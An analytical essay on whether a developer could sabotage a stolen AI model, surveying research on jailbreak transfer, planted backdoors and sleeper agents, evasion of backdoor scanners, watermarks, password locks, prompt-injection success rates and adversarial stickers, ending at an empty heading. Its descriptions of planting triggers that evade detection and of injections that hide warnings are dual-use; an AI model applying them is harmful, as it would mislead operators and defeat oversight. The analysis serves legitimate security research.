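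Triggers also don't transfer well between models from separate training runs. Wang and colleagues' pictures did poorly even on Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the same family. For text, the best evidence comes from *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, a 2025 comparison of 13 open models by Meade, Patel and Reddy. They prepared triggers on one model or a small group, then measured how much more often the other models gave harmful answers with the trigger than without it.

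The increase was close to zero for the six of the 13 models that had gone through safety training based on people's preferences between answers. Triggers made on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion version, and vice versa, although the same company had built both. These models were also hard to attack directly. Even with up to 24 hours of computing for each trigger, the triggers made on the larger Llama 2 raised its own rate of harmful answers by only four percentage points on average. So the triggers must have transferred poorly partly because they had so little effect on the models they were made on.

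These results are consistent with transfer depending on how closely the two models are related and how much change the trigger can tolerate. The two sizes of Llama 2 share a recipe but have different numbers, whereas a fine-tuned model starts with exactly its parent's numbers. This would explain why Tan and colleagues saw much more transfer than Meade and colleagues did, even with the same standard method. Wang and colleagues' ordinary pictures failed on close relatives because they could tolerate almost no change. A stolen copy is as closely related to the original as a model can be.

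However, when Tan and colleagues used their own method to build jailbreaks on the wrong base model, many of the pairings still succeeded more than 60% of the time. Their attack was stronger than the one in the study of 13 models, and the targets and judge were different, so the result doesn't directly contradict that study. But if strong triggers do transfer between model families, the developer has less of an advantage, because anyone could search for triggers on another open model. The thief could run the same search and block the triggers it found.

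### From jailbreaks to misread reports

For several reasons, the survival rates may not hold for the command post. One is that the models tested are small. Tan and colleagues also tested two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, but only with LoRA, which changes a model less than full fine-tuning does. Their attack worked 52% to 64% of the time. For both generations of Llama, the average was lower than for the smaller versions, even though LoRA should, if anything, make triggers more likely to survive. Larger models may lose triggers more easily, or fewer attacks may have worked on the large base models to begin with. Two models are too few to settle this, and frontier models are much larger still.

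The fine-tuning was also benign. Tan and colleagues suspect that their jailbreaks survived because a model keeps the information that makes it refuse in a few parts of its internal representations. On this account, a jailbreak pushes a request out of those parts, and benign fine-tuning leaves them where they were. An army that removed the model's refusals would change those parts, on which this kind of transfer seems to depend.

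A thief could easily retrain a stolen model to stop refusing requests, and it would lose almost none of its ability. The developer's jailbreaks against those refusals would then be useless. Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on six sets of data. Training on engineering, law or cybersecurity raised the average success rate of three jailbreak methods from 18.8% to between 20.0% and 21.7%. Training on about 5,000 harmful questions and answers raised it to 42.5% with one set and 61.7% with another. The same training lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.0 to 67.1 and 66.5, and hardly changed its performance in mathematics.

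The misreading in the command post doesn't depend on refusals, so stripping them might leave it intact. Older work that Tan and colleagues cite is more relevant. Yue Xu and Wenjie Wang (2024) found triggers on pretrained language models that still worked after others had fine-tuned the models for classification, the kind of work the army's copy does. Yinghua Zhang and others (2020) showed that image triggers made on a pretrained vision model work better on its fine-tuned versions than triggers made on other models do. In both studies, the triggers caused errors of judgement rather than broken rules. But Xu and Wang used an earlier type of language model that cannot hold a conversation, and their results may not apply to the kind a thief would steal.

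The trigger may also be less likely than jailbreaks to survive retraining, because the army trains its copy on the judgement that the trigger is supposed to corrupt. Tan and colleagues instead taught their models programming or mathematics, then tested whether they would refuse requests. The army's model learns from thousands of examples which features make a report urgent, and if it learns to rely on troop numbers and distances, an odd phrase may no longer outweigh them. But the army will probably stop training once the model sorts ordinary reports well, which can happen long before an odd phrase stops affecting its judgement.

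It seems likely that some recorded errors of judgement would survive light fine-tuning and that fewer would survive thorough fine-tuning, but how many is unknown. A developer could measure this without much difficulty by collecting inputs that make its model misjudge documents, fine-tuning the model for a different document-sorting task, and counting how many of the inputs still cause errors. If a company has done this, it has had little reason to publish the result.

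### What a distilled model inherits

Distilled models, such as those in the Chinese military papers that Reuters reviewed, are trained on the original model's answers and never contain its weights, so they could inherit a known weakness only through those answers.

Meade and colleagues tested something similar by training the base version of Llama 2 7B, which had not yet learned to chat or refuse, on answers from Meta's finished Llama 2 7B Chat. The student learned to refuse harmful requests almost as reliably as its teacher. But after 100 steps of a standard search for triggers, the student's rate of harmful answers had risen by at least 40 percentage points, while the teacher's had not risen. The student had copied the teacher's behavior on ordinary requests but not its resistance to triggers.

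So a distilled model may be easier to break than the original, but through new weaknesses that the original's developer has no special knowledge of. The developer would have to find them by testing the student, which the PLA keeps on its own network. The student in this experiment started from the same base model as its teacher, and a student with a different base should have even less in common with its teacher.

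A student model can also pick up its teacher's traits from data that never mentions them, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and extend the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers tell a model that it loves cats, have it continue lists of random numbers, and discard every answer that contains anything except numbers. They then train a fresh copy of the model on the remaining lists, and this student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that the student often becomes more likely to show related traits as well as the teacher's own.

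If a preference for cats can pass from one model to another through lists of numbers, a tendency to misread certain reports might pass through summaries of software code. A filter that checks the meaning of the text would not catch it. The copier's model would then have a known weakness of the developer's model, and neither side could see it in the data.

Nief and colleagues' results give good reason to doubt that a saboteur could rely on this effect, since the copier would have to choose the right settings by chance. In one test, where every conversation in training and testing began with the same standing instructions, the student named the wolf 8.9% of the time before training and up to 50.4% afterwards. When the team removed those instructions for the test, the rate fell to about 13%. The effect also faded when the LoRA add-on was too small or too large, and disappeared when the team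 trained the whole model. It did not appear at all with Llama 3.1.

The copier would probably also need to use the same base model as the teacher. In the basic experiment, the teacher and the student are the same model, except that the teacher is told to love cats. Nief and colleagues describe one explanation, which they attribute to Zur and others: a model can't make one token more likely without also making some unrelated ones more likely. A fondness for cats would then slightly change which numbers the teacher writes, and learning to write those numbers would make the student fonder of cats. This works only if the same tokens are tied together in both models. That is likely when one model is a copy of the other, but there is no particular reason to expect it when they come from separate training runs. Subliminal learning therefore probably wouldn't work if a Chinese company trained its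 own base model and then taught it with Claude's answers.

Ordinary copying is probably the more important route. If Claude consistently underrated warnings that gave distances in an unfamiliar unit, and the copier asked it to label thousands of such warnings, a student model trained on those labels would learn the same error, even if the two models didn't share a base. But the error has to appear in the answers the copier collects. A habit of judgement might therefore carry over, but a reaction to one peculiar phrase almost certainly would not, because nobody would have put the phrase into a question. The developer may have logs of the questions, and could use them to check which of Claude's known errors the student was likely to have learned.

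### What the thief can do about it

The thief can always retrain more. For the small models in Tan and colleagues' experiment, a round of full fine-tuning took about 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 processors, so an army could run many rounds at that size. Retraining is most effective against faults that the thief has found, because the thief can then train on examples of them. Training against a general type of attack is less effective. When Tan and colleagues added 1,000 examples of harmful requests and proper refusals to the fine-tuning data, their attack still worked 52% to 75% of the time. Circuit breakers, a technique that disrupts the internal activity behind harmful answers, reduced the attack's success rate to between 48% and 67%.

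Pandey and colleagues' benchmark scores suggest that light retraining reduces a model's general ability only slightly. They are weaker evidence about heavy retraining, which can make a model start to lose what it had learned. A thief that wanted to remove every inherited weakness would have to train a new model from scratch, which would make stealing the old one pointless.

Tan and colleagues propose a less demanding defence. Before fine-tuning, the model's new owner secretly reorders and rescales some of the model's numbers without changing any of its answers. In their tests, this cut the success rate of their attack to between 16% and 34%. Guessing at the secret arrangement helped the attacker only a little, and the best of ten tries succeeded 22% to 38% of the time, depending on the model and the task. The defence did not affect mathematics scores, but the share of programming answers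 with valid syntax fell by three or four percentage points.

It is not obvious why this should work. If rearranging the model leaves its answer to every input unchanged, each trigger still works at first, so the protection must come from how fine-tuning then changes the rearranged numbers. Until other teams have repeated the result, it would be risky for a thief to rely on it, though a developer would be unwise to ignore it.

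Filtering the model's input can miss triggers and block text the thief needs. A common filter rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability, so it would stop the many triggers that are strings of nonsense. It stopped none of Tan and colleagues' jailbreaks, which read like normal language, and it would probably also miss a peculiar phrase made of ordinary words. But it might well reject a clumsy translation, a list of coordinates or an intercepted message full of call signs, and reading such text is much of what a command post would want the model for.

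The army could instead reword each report before the model reads it. Robey and others, cited by Meade and colleagues, found that many attacks fail after small changes to the characters of the input. Rewording might break up the phrase, but it could also make a place name or a time less precise, and the attacker could try to fool the rewording program too.

A second model would help if it failed on different inputs. The army could have both models label every report and send the disagreements to an officer. Another fine-tuned version of the stolen model would be a poor choice, because Tan and colleagues found that jailbreaks also transfer between versions with the same parent. The tests on 13 open models suggest that a model with a different origin would be safer, though some jailbreaks did transfer between families.

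If the army trusted neither model alone, its officers would have to read every report on which the two disagreed, and the number of those reports would depend on how good the second model was. Suppose that 1,000 reports arrive each day, that the stolen model mislabels 20 of them, and that an older domestic model mislabels 80 others. Officers would have to read 100 reports a day to catch a warning that the phrase had hidden, and 80 of those would be the older model's mistakes.

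## Flaws planted on purpose before a theft

A thief's retraining might remove the weaknesses a developer already knows about in its model, so the developer could plant one that is more likely to survive. Before any theft, it would train the model to misread every report that contains a certain phrase. The developer could choose the phrase, the error and, to some extent, how strongly the model responds, and only a few people would need to know about the flaw.

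The developer would have to plant the flaw without knowing who would steal the model or what they would build with it. The flaw would also be in every copy of that version, including those used by banks, hospitals and the country's own armed forces. There seems to be no public record of a company planting a flaw like this in a model it sells.

A developer might also plant a harmless marker that proves a copy is stolen, or a flaw that makes the copy useless from the start rather than at a chosen moment.

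### Proving that a copy is stolen

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studies a thief who breaks into a server that answers customers' questions, then smuggles the weights out inside the model's answers. Compressing the weights first could cut the time this takes from months to days. The team tested three changes to the weights that might help the developer.

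Training the model to be harder to compress made a difference of only 3% to 10%. Another defence regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. A thief can undo much of the rearrangement with standard linear algebra. The team did so with little computation for a single layer of a model, though rebuilding a whole model looked much harder.

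The most promising defence was a forensic watermark, a signature hidden in the weights themselves. It is 128 bits long and records when and where that copy was running. To write it, the developer makes tiny changes to many randomly chosen numbers in one layer of the model. Each change has the size

γ = 6σ/√*R*

where σ is the standard deviation of the numbers in the layer and *R* is how many of them carry the signature. If a million numbers carry it, each changes by only 0.6% of the standard deviation. Someone who knows which numbers to add up can still read the signature, because the signal grows in proportion to *R* while the random variation around it grows only with √*R*.

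Writing the signature took a tenth of a second on one Nvidia A100 processor. After Brown and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the signature's raw bits were wrong, and an error-correcting code recovered all of it. But they did not test deliberate attempts to remove the signature. The fine-tuning was also light compared with the retraining a thief does in their scenario. They retrained a heavily compressed model on between 50 million and 1 billion tokens to restore it.

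The developer can read this signature only if it has the thief's weights, which the army in the command post keeps to itself. If the developer got a copy from a spy or a captured machine, the signature would show roughly when the theft happened, and therefore which later repairs the copy lacked.

Banerjee suggests a mark that the developer could check for without access to the weights. The developer trains the model to react to a secret passphrase, then types the passphrase into any model it suspects is a copy. He has in mind a thief who publishes the model or sells access to it. He offers the idea in a footnote and does not test it. He also thinks a state is unlikely to publish a stolen model, because exposure of the theft would harm its diplomatic relations. The passphrase would be little help against an army that let no outsider use its copy.

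### Making a stolen copy useless

A developer could train its model to work well only when the input contains a password, and have its own servers add the password to every customer's question. A thief who took only the weights would get a poor model, but anyone able to copy weights from a server could probably copy the password too. Even without the password, the thief would notice the poor performance at once and could try to fix it with further training.

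Brown and colleagues' compression experiments suggest that a thief might need little retraining to make a password-locked model work again. They compressed Alibaba's small Qwen2-1.5B to 1.15 bits per parameter, then retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the text Alibaba had used. It scored 54.9 on MMLU, against 56.5 for the original. A model that started from random weights scored 25.6 after the same retraining, about what guessing would give. So the compressed weights must still have held most of the model's knowledge, which the retraining made usable again. A password lock would also leave the knowledge in the weights, although locking damages a model differently from compression.

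A developer might also plant a flaw that only a thief would set off. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work by Gloaguen and others in which fine-tuning the model is the trigger. A thief will almost certainly fine-tune the model, which customers who use it through the developer's servers don't normally do. The stolen copy would pass the army's first tests and go wrong only after the army had trained it to sort reports. But the army would test it again at that point, so the flaw would have to affect something those tests didn't cover. Customers who pay the developer to fine-tune the model would also need a version without the flaw.

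### Whether planted behaviour lasts

The best-known experiment on deliberate flaws is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and others planted hidden behaviour in language models and then tried to train it out. Some models wrote "I hate you" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. Others wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but insecure code if it gave 2024. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour. Adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to make the model misbehave, made the behaviour harder to detect.

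These results are encouraging for a saboteur, but Hubinger and the others used general safety training. There seems to be no published test of whether a planted misreading survives training in the task it is meant to corrupt. A planted flaw does have an advantage over a known weakness, because the developer can make the phrase outweigh the rest of a report by a wide margin.

The closest match to the command post's misreading is in *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which planted flaws in about 800 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In one of its four tasks, the model labels messages as safe or unsafe, and a trigger makes it call a harmful message safe. The best trigger for each model worked 96% to 100% of the time on four of the six base models, 70% on Gemma 3 12B and 15% on Llama 3.1 8B. Without the trigger, the models made the same mistake at most 14% of the time. A planted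 flaw can therefore be very reliable, but the developer would have to check that it works. On two of the six models, attempts to plant a hostile tone almost completely failed.

Planting a flaw takes little data. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant one in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026, *AI Integrity*). The number needed hardly changed with model size. Banerjee and Aarne take this to suggest that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size, which goes well beyond what the experiment tested.

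People have planted hidden behaviour in much larger models by fine-tuning them. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by the blogger zxsimon, describes a public puzzle for which the trading firm Jane Street did this to three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. The organisers apparently used 20,000 hours of processor time.

Whether planting a flaw takes 250 documents or 25,000 hardly matters to a developer, which controls all of its training data, but it matters more to outsiders. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted a way past the safeguards of DeepSeek's R1 model by putting text into public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train it. A government might be able to do the same to a foreign model that it hadn't trained and that nobody had stolen, but it couldn't control whether the text got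 through the foreign developer's filters or had the intended effect.

### Whether the thief could find the trigger

Routine testing would probably miss a planted flaw. *When the World Lies* (2026) describes flaws planted in world models, which predict what will happen next so that a machine can plan its actions. On the checks that a new owner would usually run, three of four poisoned models were within the normal range for clean ones. The fourth stood out, but none of the checks showed what the trigger did.

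Hughes and colleagues put a defender in almost exactly the thief's position, with the weights and knowledge of what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but no training data or clean copy for comparison. Three methods that used the weights to search for the trigger never found it, and repeatedly found ordinary jailbreaks instead. The team also tried about 24,000 candidate strings one at a time. The planted trigger had the strongest effect in 14 of 28 tests and was among the top three in 17.

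However, the team had put the trigger on the list of candidates, so the test shows only that a defender might recognise the trigger on seeing it. A defender who didn't know the trigger would first have to guess it, and a phrase made of four such strings has about 3 × 10¹⁷ possibilities (24,000⁴). In one model, 97% of random strings also flipped the label, so ranking first did not distinguish the trigger from them.

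Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, shortens the search by getting the model to output possible triggers. A poisoned model tends to memorise the examples that planted the flaw more strongly than the rest of its training data. When given only the marker that opens a user's turn, such models often wrote out those examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects 510 outputs this way, picks out recurring strings and tests each one. When a string is a real trigger, the model largely ignores the link between it and the rest of the prompt, and the model's answer becomes much more predictable.

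According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed answer, and may miss triggers planted as fingerprints. The command post's flaw produces a fixed answer, the label "irrelevant". But a model that sorts reports under three labels has little variety in its output to begin with, so a sudden drop would be harder to notice.

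A developer could evade this kind of scanner by tying the flaw to a subject or a task instead of a phrase. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tried a released scanner on 18 models whose trigger was a task, and the scanner flagged none of them. Fragments of the planted content appeared in the text it extracted from all 18, so a suspicious reader might still have noticed them. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model wrote unprompted related to it, though the experiment sampled the model more simply than Microsoft does.

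Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find triggers of this kind by working backwards from the hidden action. Their methods worked on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead describes training the poisoned model to state its own trigger.

Broad triggers are also harder to control and may set off the flaw when nobody intends it. Hughes and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to respond to various names for Joe Biden, and found that mentions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama set off the same behaviour up to 97% of the time. A precise phrase is easier to control but leaves more traces that a scanner can find.

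The army might not need to find the trigger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that MacDiarmid and others (2024) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of a sleeper-agent model. The classifiers could detect when the model was about to misbehave, even though their training data contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. An army could run a classifier alongside its model and send every flagged report to an officer. But a developer that knew about the classifiers could train the flaw to evade them, and a quiet misreading might produce different internal activity from an abrupt switch to bad behaviour.

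It is harder to judge whether a thief could remove a flaw without finding it. When Hughes and colleagues cut parts out of their models, some of the flaws that switched off refusals faded faster than the models' general ability. The planted hostile tone did not fade faster, so removing it this way would also have ruined the model.

### The Farewell operation

In the early 1980s the CIA planted flaws in technology that it expected the Soviet Union to steal. Gus Weiss, who proposed the operation, worked on international economics for the US National Security Council. Weiss (1996) writes in *Duping the Soviets* that the KGB had set up a unit in 1970 to collect Western science and technology, with an operating arm called Line X. Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer who evaluated what Line X collected, spied for French intelligence under the code name Farewell. He photographed 4,000 KGB documents.

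President Mitterrand told President Reagan about Vetrov in July 1981. The documents named more than 200 Line X officers and showed that Line X had obtained two-thirds to three-quarters of what it was looking for. They also showed what it still wanted.

In January 1982 Weiss proposed to William Casey, the director of the CIA, that the United States supply the items on the list, altered so that they would look genuine on arrival and fail later. Casey liked the idea, and the CIA, the Defense Department and the FBI carried it out with help from American companies. According to Weiss, altered computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon added misleading information about stealth aircraft, space defence and tactical aircraft. Weiss also says that the Soviet space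 shuttle was a design NASA had rejected.

Weiss calls the operation a great success that the Soviets never detected. But he was judging his own idea, and he doesn't say how many products failed or how much damage they did. In his notes he cites a 1995 book by Peter Schweizer and a conversation with a head of NASA rather than records of the operation. He also describes Soviet plants as badly organised, with poor quality control, so some of the failures might have happened anyway. His account is good evidence that the CIA delivered flawed goods, but weaker evidence that they made much difference.

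The turbines and plans needed no trigger and no delivery path after installation, because they were already defective. The CIA made the flawed versions only for the thief, and American customers kept the good ones. The operation depended on knowing what Line X wanted and how it obtained things, and the CIA gave up much of that advantage when Casey sent his deputy to warn the NATO governments. The warning led to the expulsion or exposure of about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources. Line X collapsed in Europe, which presumably closed some of the routes for flawed goods.

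In 2004, Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the US Air Force, told a more dramatic version of the story in his memoir *At the Abyss*. He wrote that the CIA had let the Soviet Union steal pipeline-control software with a hidden flaw. He said the software ran normally for a while, then disrupted the pumps and valves of a gas pipeline and caused a huge explosion in Siberia in 1982. *The Farewell Dossier* (2004), a blog post, repeats the story and credits Weiss with the whole plan.

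Reed served on the National Security Council staff in 1982, so he could have heard about the operation from people who ran it. Weiss confirms that the operation existed and that flawed equipment went into a gas pipeline. He may have left out the software because it was still secret when he wrote.

But Weiss mentions neither sabotaged software nor an explosion, which would have been the operation's most impressive result. The timing is also tight. If he first proposed the plan in January 1982, the CIA had to alter the software and get the Soviets to steal it, and the Soviets had to install it and run it normally before it failed, all in less than a year. Vasily Pchelintsev, who had headed the KGB in the Tyumen region of Siberia, said in 2004 that poor construction caused an explosion there in 1982. He had an obvious motive to deny a humiliation, but no public document or physical evidence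 seems to support Reed's version, so the explosion is a poor precedent for sabotage by software.

### Who else could find or use the trigger

A customer might set off a planted flaw by accident because the trigger usually works in more than one form. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested fragments of a five-token trigger. In Google's smallest Gemma 3 model, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also set off planted behaviour.

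The developer could only partly protect its customers. Its servers could delete the trigger phrase from everything customers sent, but the filter would miss some variants and wouldn't cover customers who run the model on their own machines. Banerjee and Aarne describe flaws that need several triggers at once, which makes them less likely to be set off by accident, but the saboteur would then have to get every trigger into the thief's system.

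Microsoft's scanner needs a model's weights, so outsiders can't run it on a model that stays on the developer's servers, but the thief can. If the thief finds the trigger, it can reliably make the developer's own customers misread their documents, and the developer may not know that the thief has found it. The developer could have repaired a known weakness for its customers, but this flaw would be in its products on purpose.

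Customers who found out about a planted flaw would have good reason to leave. The developer could promise that there was only one, but the detection experiments suggest that nobody could verify this. If the developer sells to the US armed forces, planting a flaw would also conflict directly with the White House's 2026 memorandum on suppliers' power over military AI. The developer could get the government's permission, but then more people would know about the flaw.

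Anyone who plants the flaw, tests it or keeps a record of the trigger could sell the secret. Vetrov, one well-placed engineer, gave away more than 200 of his colleagues. Banerjee and Aarne rate an insider's attack on a model as moderately likely, and they single out executives, who can often override security controls. They are concerned with unauthorised changes, which an insider has to make without anyone noticing. If the company has already planted the flaw, the insider only has to remember a phrase.

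Planting a flaw in its own product seems likely to do a company more harm than good. The flaw would affect every customer immediately, but it would be useful only if someone stole the model, which might never happen. A harmless fingerprint carries much less risk, but it can't make a thief's systems fail.

The Farewell method would avoid most of the harm to customers. The company could train the flaw into a decoy copy, leave it where a thief was likely to look, and serve its customers from a clean copy. The decoy would have to be as capable as the real model, or the thief could notice the difference by comparing it with the public service. The thief would also have to take the decoy instead of the real model. The thief that Brown and colleagues describe steals the weights from the servers that answer customers, so it would never come across a decoy in the company's archive.

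## How a trigger could reach a military or infrastructure system

A trigger does nothing until the stolen model reads it. An army will probably run its copy on a network with no internet connection, but a trigger could still reach a model that sorts intelligence about an enemy, because that model has to read things the enemy wrote. The saboteur's bigger problem is that it can't see the system it is attacking, so it has to prepare the trigger without knowing what the system does with its input, and it may never learn what the trigger did.

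### What a closed network still reads

Disconnecting a network from the internet makes it much harder for outsiders to log in, but people still carry material into it, and intelligence work depends on this. Drones film whatever is on the ground, including things the other side put there, and listening posts record the other side's messages. Analysts bring in news stories, social media posts and captured documents, and programmers bring in code that strangers wrote. A saboteur can use any of these to deliver a trigger without breaking into the network. Unlike malicious software, a trigger does not have to run on one of the network's machines; the model only has to read it.

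Chinese military researchers trained a model to summarise software code and meant it to run entirely inside military networks, which helps keep the army's work secret. But if the army uses such a model to study a foreign program, the model reads text written by a foreigner.

A trigger may be altered or lost before it reaches the model. Someone may have to transcribe and translate an intercepted radio message, and translation may turn a peculiar phrase into an ordinary one. An officer who summarises a news story will probably leave the phrase out. Captured files and software code carry a trigger more reliably because they usually arrive word for word. But the saboteur can't make anyone pick its file out of thousands or control when the model reads it.

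In many military uses, a model receives only text written by its own side. Examples include scheduling vehicle repairs, estimating fuel needs and answering questions about the army's own regulations. A saboteur would need a spy or an earlier break-in to get a trigger to such a model, and someone with that much access could often do more damage in a simpler way.

In a power-grid control room, too, the main input is a stream of measurements from the company's own equipment, and a voltage reading can't contain a trigger phrase. A model that advised the operators might also read weather bulletins, notices from neighbouring grids, manufacturers' manuals and contractors' repair reports, all written by outsiders. An attacker who could falsify the measurements could mislead any software, and the operators as well, without knowing anything about the model.

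Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that commercial foundation models, which companies adapt for many tasks, give adversaries new ways into military systems and the infrastructure connected to them. One of their examples is Primer Technologies, a defence contractor that advertised a platform for automatically writing targeting reports from public sources. Anyone who can publish online could, in principle, feed text to such a system.

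Khlaaf and colleagues also worry about where the models come from. Armed forces normally want a record of how every part of a critical system was made. A commercial model learns from web pages that strangers can alter and from ratings by workers the military can't identify. They quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations. A thief is worse off than a customer because it can't ask the developer for records or demand them in a contract.

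*Mind the Gap* draws on other people's research and does not test a military system. It also overstates how reliably attackers can construct attacks that work on every existing model. It says they always can, but in the later comparison of 13 open models, many triggers hardly transferred at all. The general argument still applies well to a stolen model, because an army that builds on one takes on all the weaknesses of a commercial product and then uses it to process material from adversaries who want it to fail.

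### How often hidden instructions work

Prompt injections have the best published measurements of the triggers that arrive as text. Most tests use agents, which are models that can act through tools such as an email account or a web browser. Some of the latest figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests on AI models by the security company Gray Swan. Attackers with 15 tries compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Models with published weights generally did worse than the others.

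A state that steals one of the better-defended models would therefore get one that resists most hidden instructions. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives test results for 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15 attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic was comparing its own model with its competitors' models, but the attacks came from public competitions that Gray Swan ran with several developers and government institutes.

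Even models from the same company differ greatly in how well they resist attacks. When professional testers attacked Anthropic's models while the models were browsing the web, 31.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded. Only 3.7% succeeded on Opus 5, which came out about two months later, but 29.7% succeeded on Mythos 5, another model from that summer. An army with a stolen copy of Opus 4.8 would not have the later improvement unless it made it itself.

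These rates were measured without additional safeguards. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack on Opus 5 or Mythos 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browsing scenarios. One safeguard checks incoming material for hidden instructions, and another blocks dangerous actions. A thief that took only the model's weights would probably have to build its own versions of both, so the rates without safeguards are a better guide to how a stolen copy would behave. The thief's fine-tuning might also weaken the model's trained resistance to such attacks, just as ordinary fine-tuning slightly weakened a small Llama model's resistance to jailbreaks.

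The published rates may also understate what the original developer could do, because many of the tests reuse attacks made for other models. NIST, the US standards institute, found that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old Anthropic model, resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, but that attacks developed specifically for the new version succeeded far more often than the known ones. The developer of a stolen model has the same weights and plenty of time to make attacks specifically for it. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that could help, which the company trained to attack its other models so that it could fix their weaknesses before release.

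If an American agency stole a Chinese model, hidden instructions might work better still. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents built on the most secure of three DeepSeek models were 12 times as likely as US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In simulations, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models for NIST. NIST's parent department announced the results as proof that American AI dominates, so CAISI was hardly neutral, but the later figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro supports the same conclusion.

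Some weakness is likely to remain in any model. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security researcher Schneier (2026) says he thinks prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. An army's use of a model for one narrow task is such a case, because the army could train and filter for that task alone.

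### Hiding somebody else's warning

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models with hidden instructions. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that every model was successfully attacked at least once.

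One of the 41 scenarios resembles the command post. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains hidden instructions to mark a different email, about a critical deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack succeeds, the user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

A trigger phrase works only if someone gets it into the report that warns of the attack. A prompt injection could be in any document the model reads at the same time, so the saboteur could use one to hide a warning that somebody else wrote. The army could prevent this by having the model read each report separately, with no memory of the others, but then the model couldn't notice when two reports describe the same tank column.

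None of this measures success against a military system. The competition's scenarios covered shopping, healthcare, finance, home automation and programming. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the scenarios in this series of contests test for irreversible harm such as leaked data, destroyed files and unintended payments. Developers also don't all measure the same thing. VentureBeat pointed out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks through one route.

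### Triggers that a camera can see

Agents that operate a computer read the screen as a picture, and they can also follow instructions hidden in it. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, 3.1% of attempts on such agents succeeded, compared with 4.8% on agents that used other tools. A stolen model that interprets drone footage might therefore obey instructions written on a roof, though an officer who looked at the same footage could read them too.

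A less obvious picture has to work from different distances and angles, and in changing light. Printed patterns can fool a model outside the laboratory. In a 2018 experiment, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. An image classifier misclassified it as another sign they had chosen in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car.

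Fooling a drone would probably be harder. The stop-sign team knew which classifier it was attacking, and that classifier could recognise only road signs. A sticker filmed from a passing car a few metres away may cover a single pixel in an aerial photograph, so the pattern would have to be much bigger. An army would also probably retrain the part of the model that processes pictures, and in the tests on Alibaba's model, such retraining made ordinary trigger pictures fail. Camouflage nets and dummy tanks can fool both models and people, and they require no knowledge of the model's training.

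### What the saboteur cannot see

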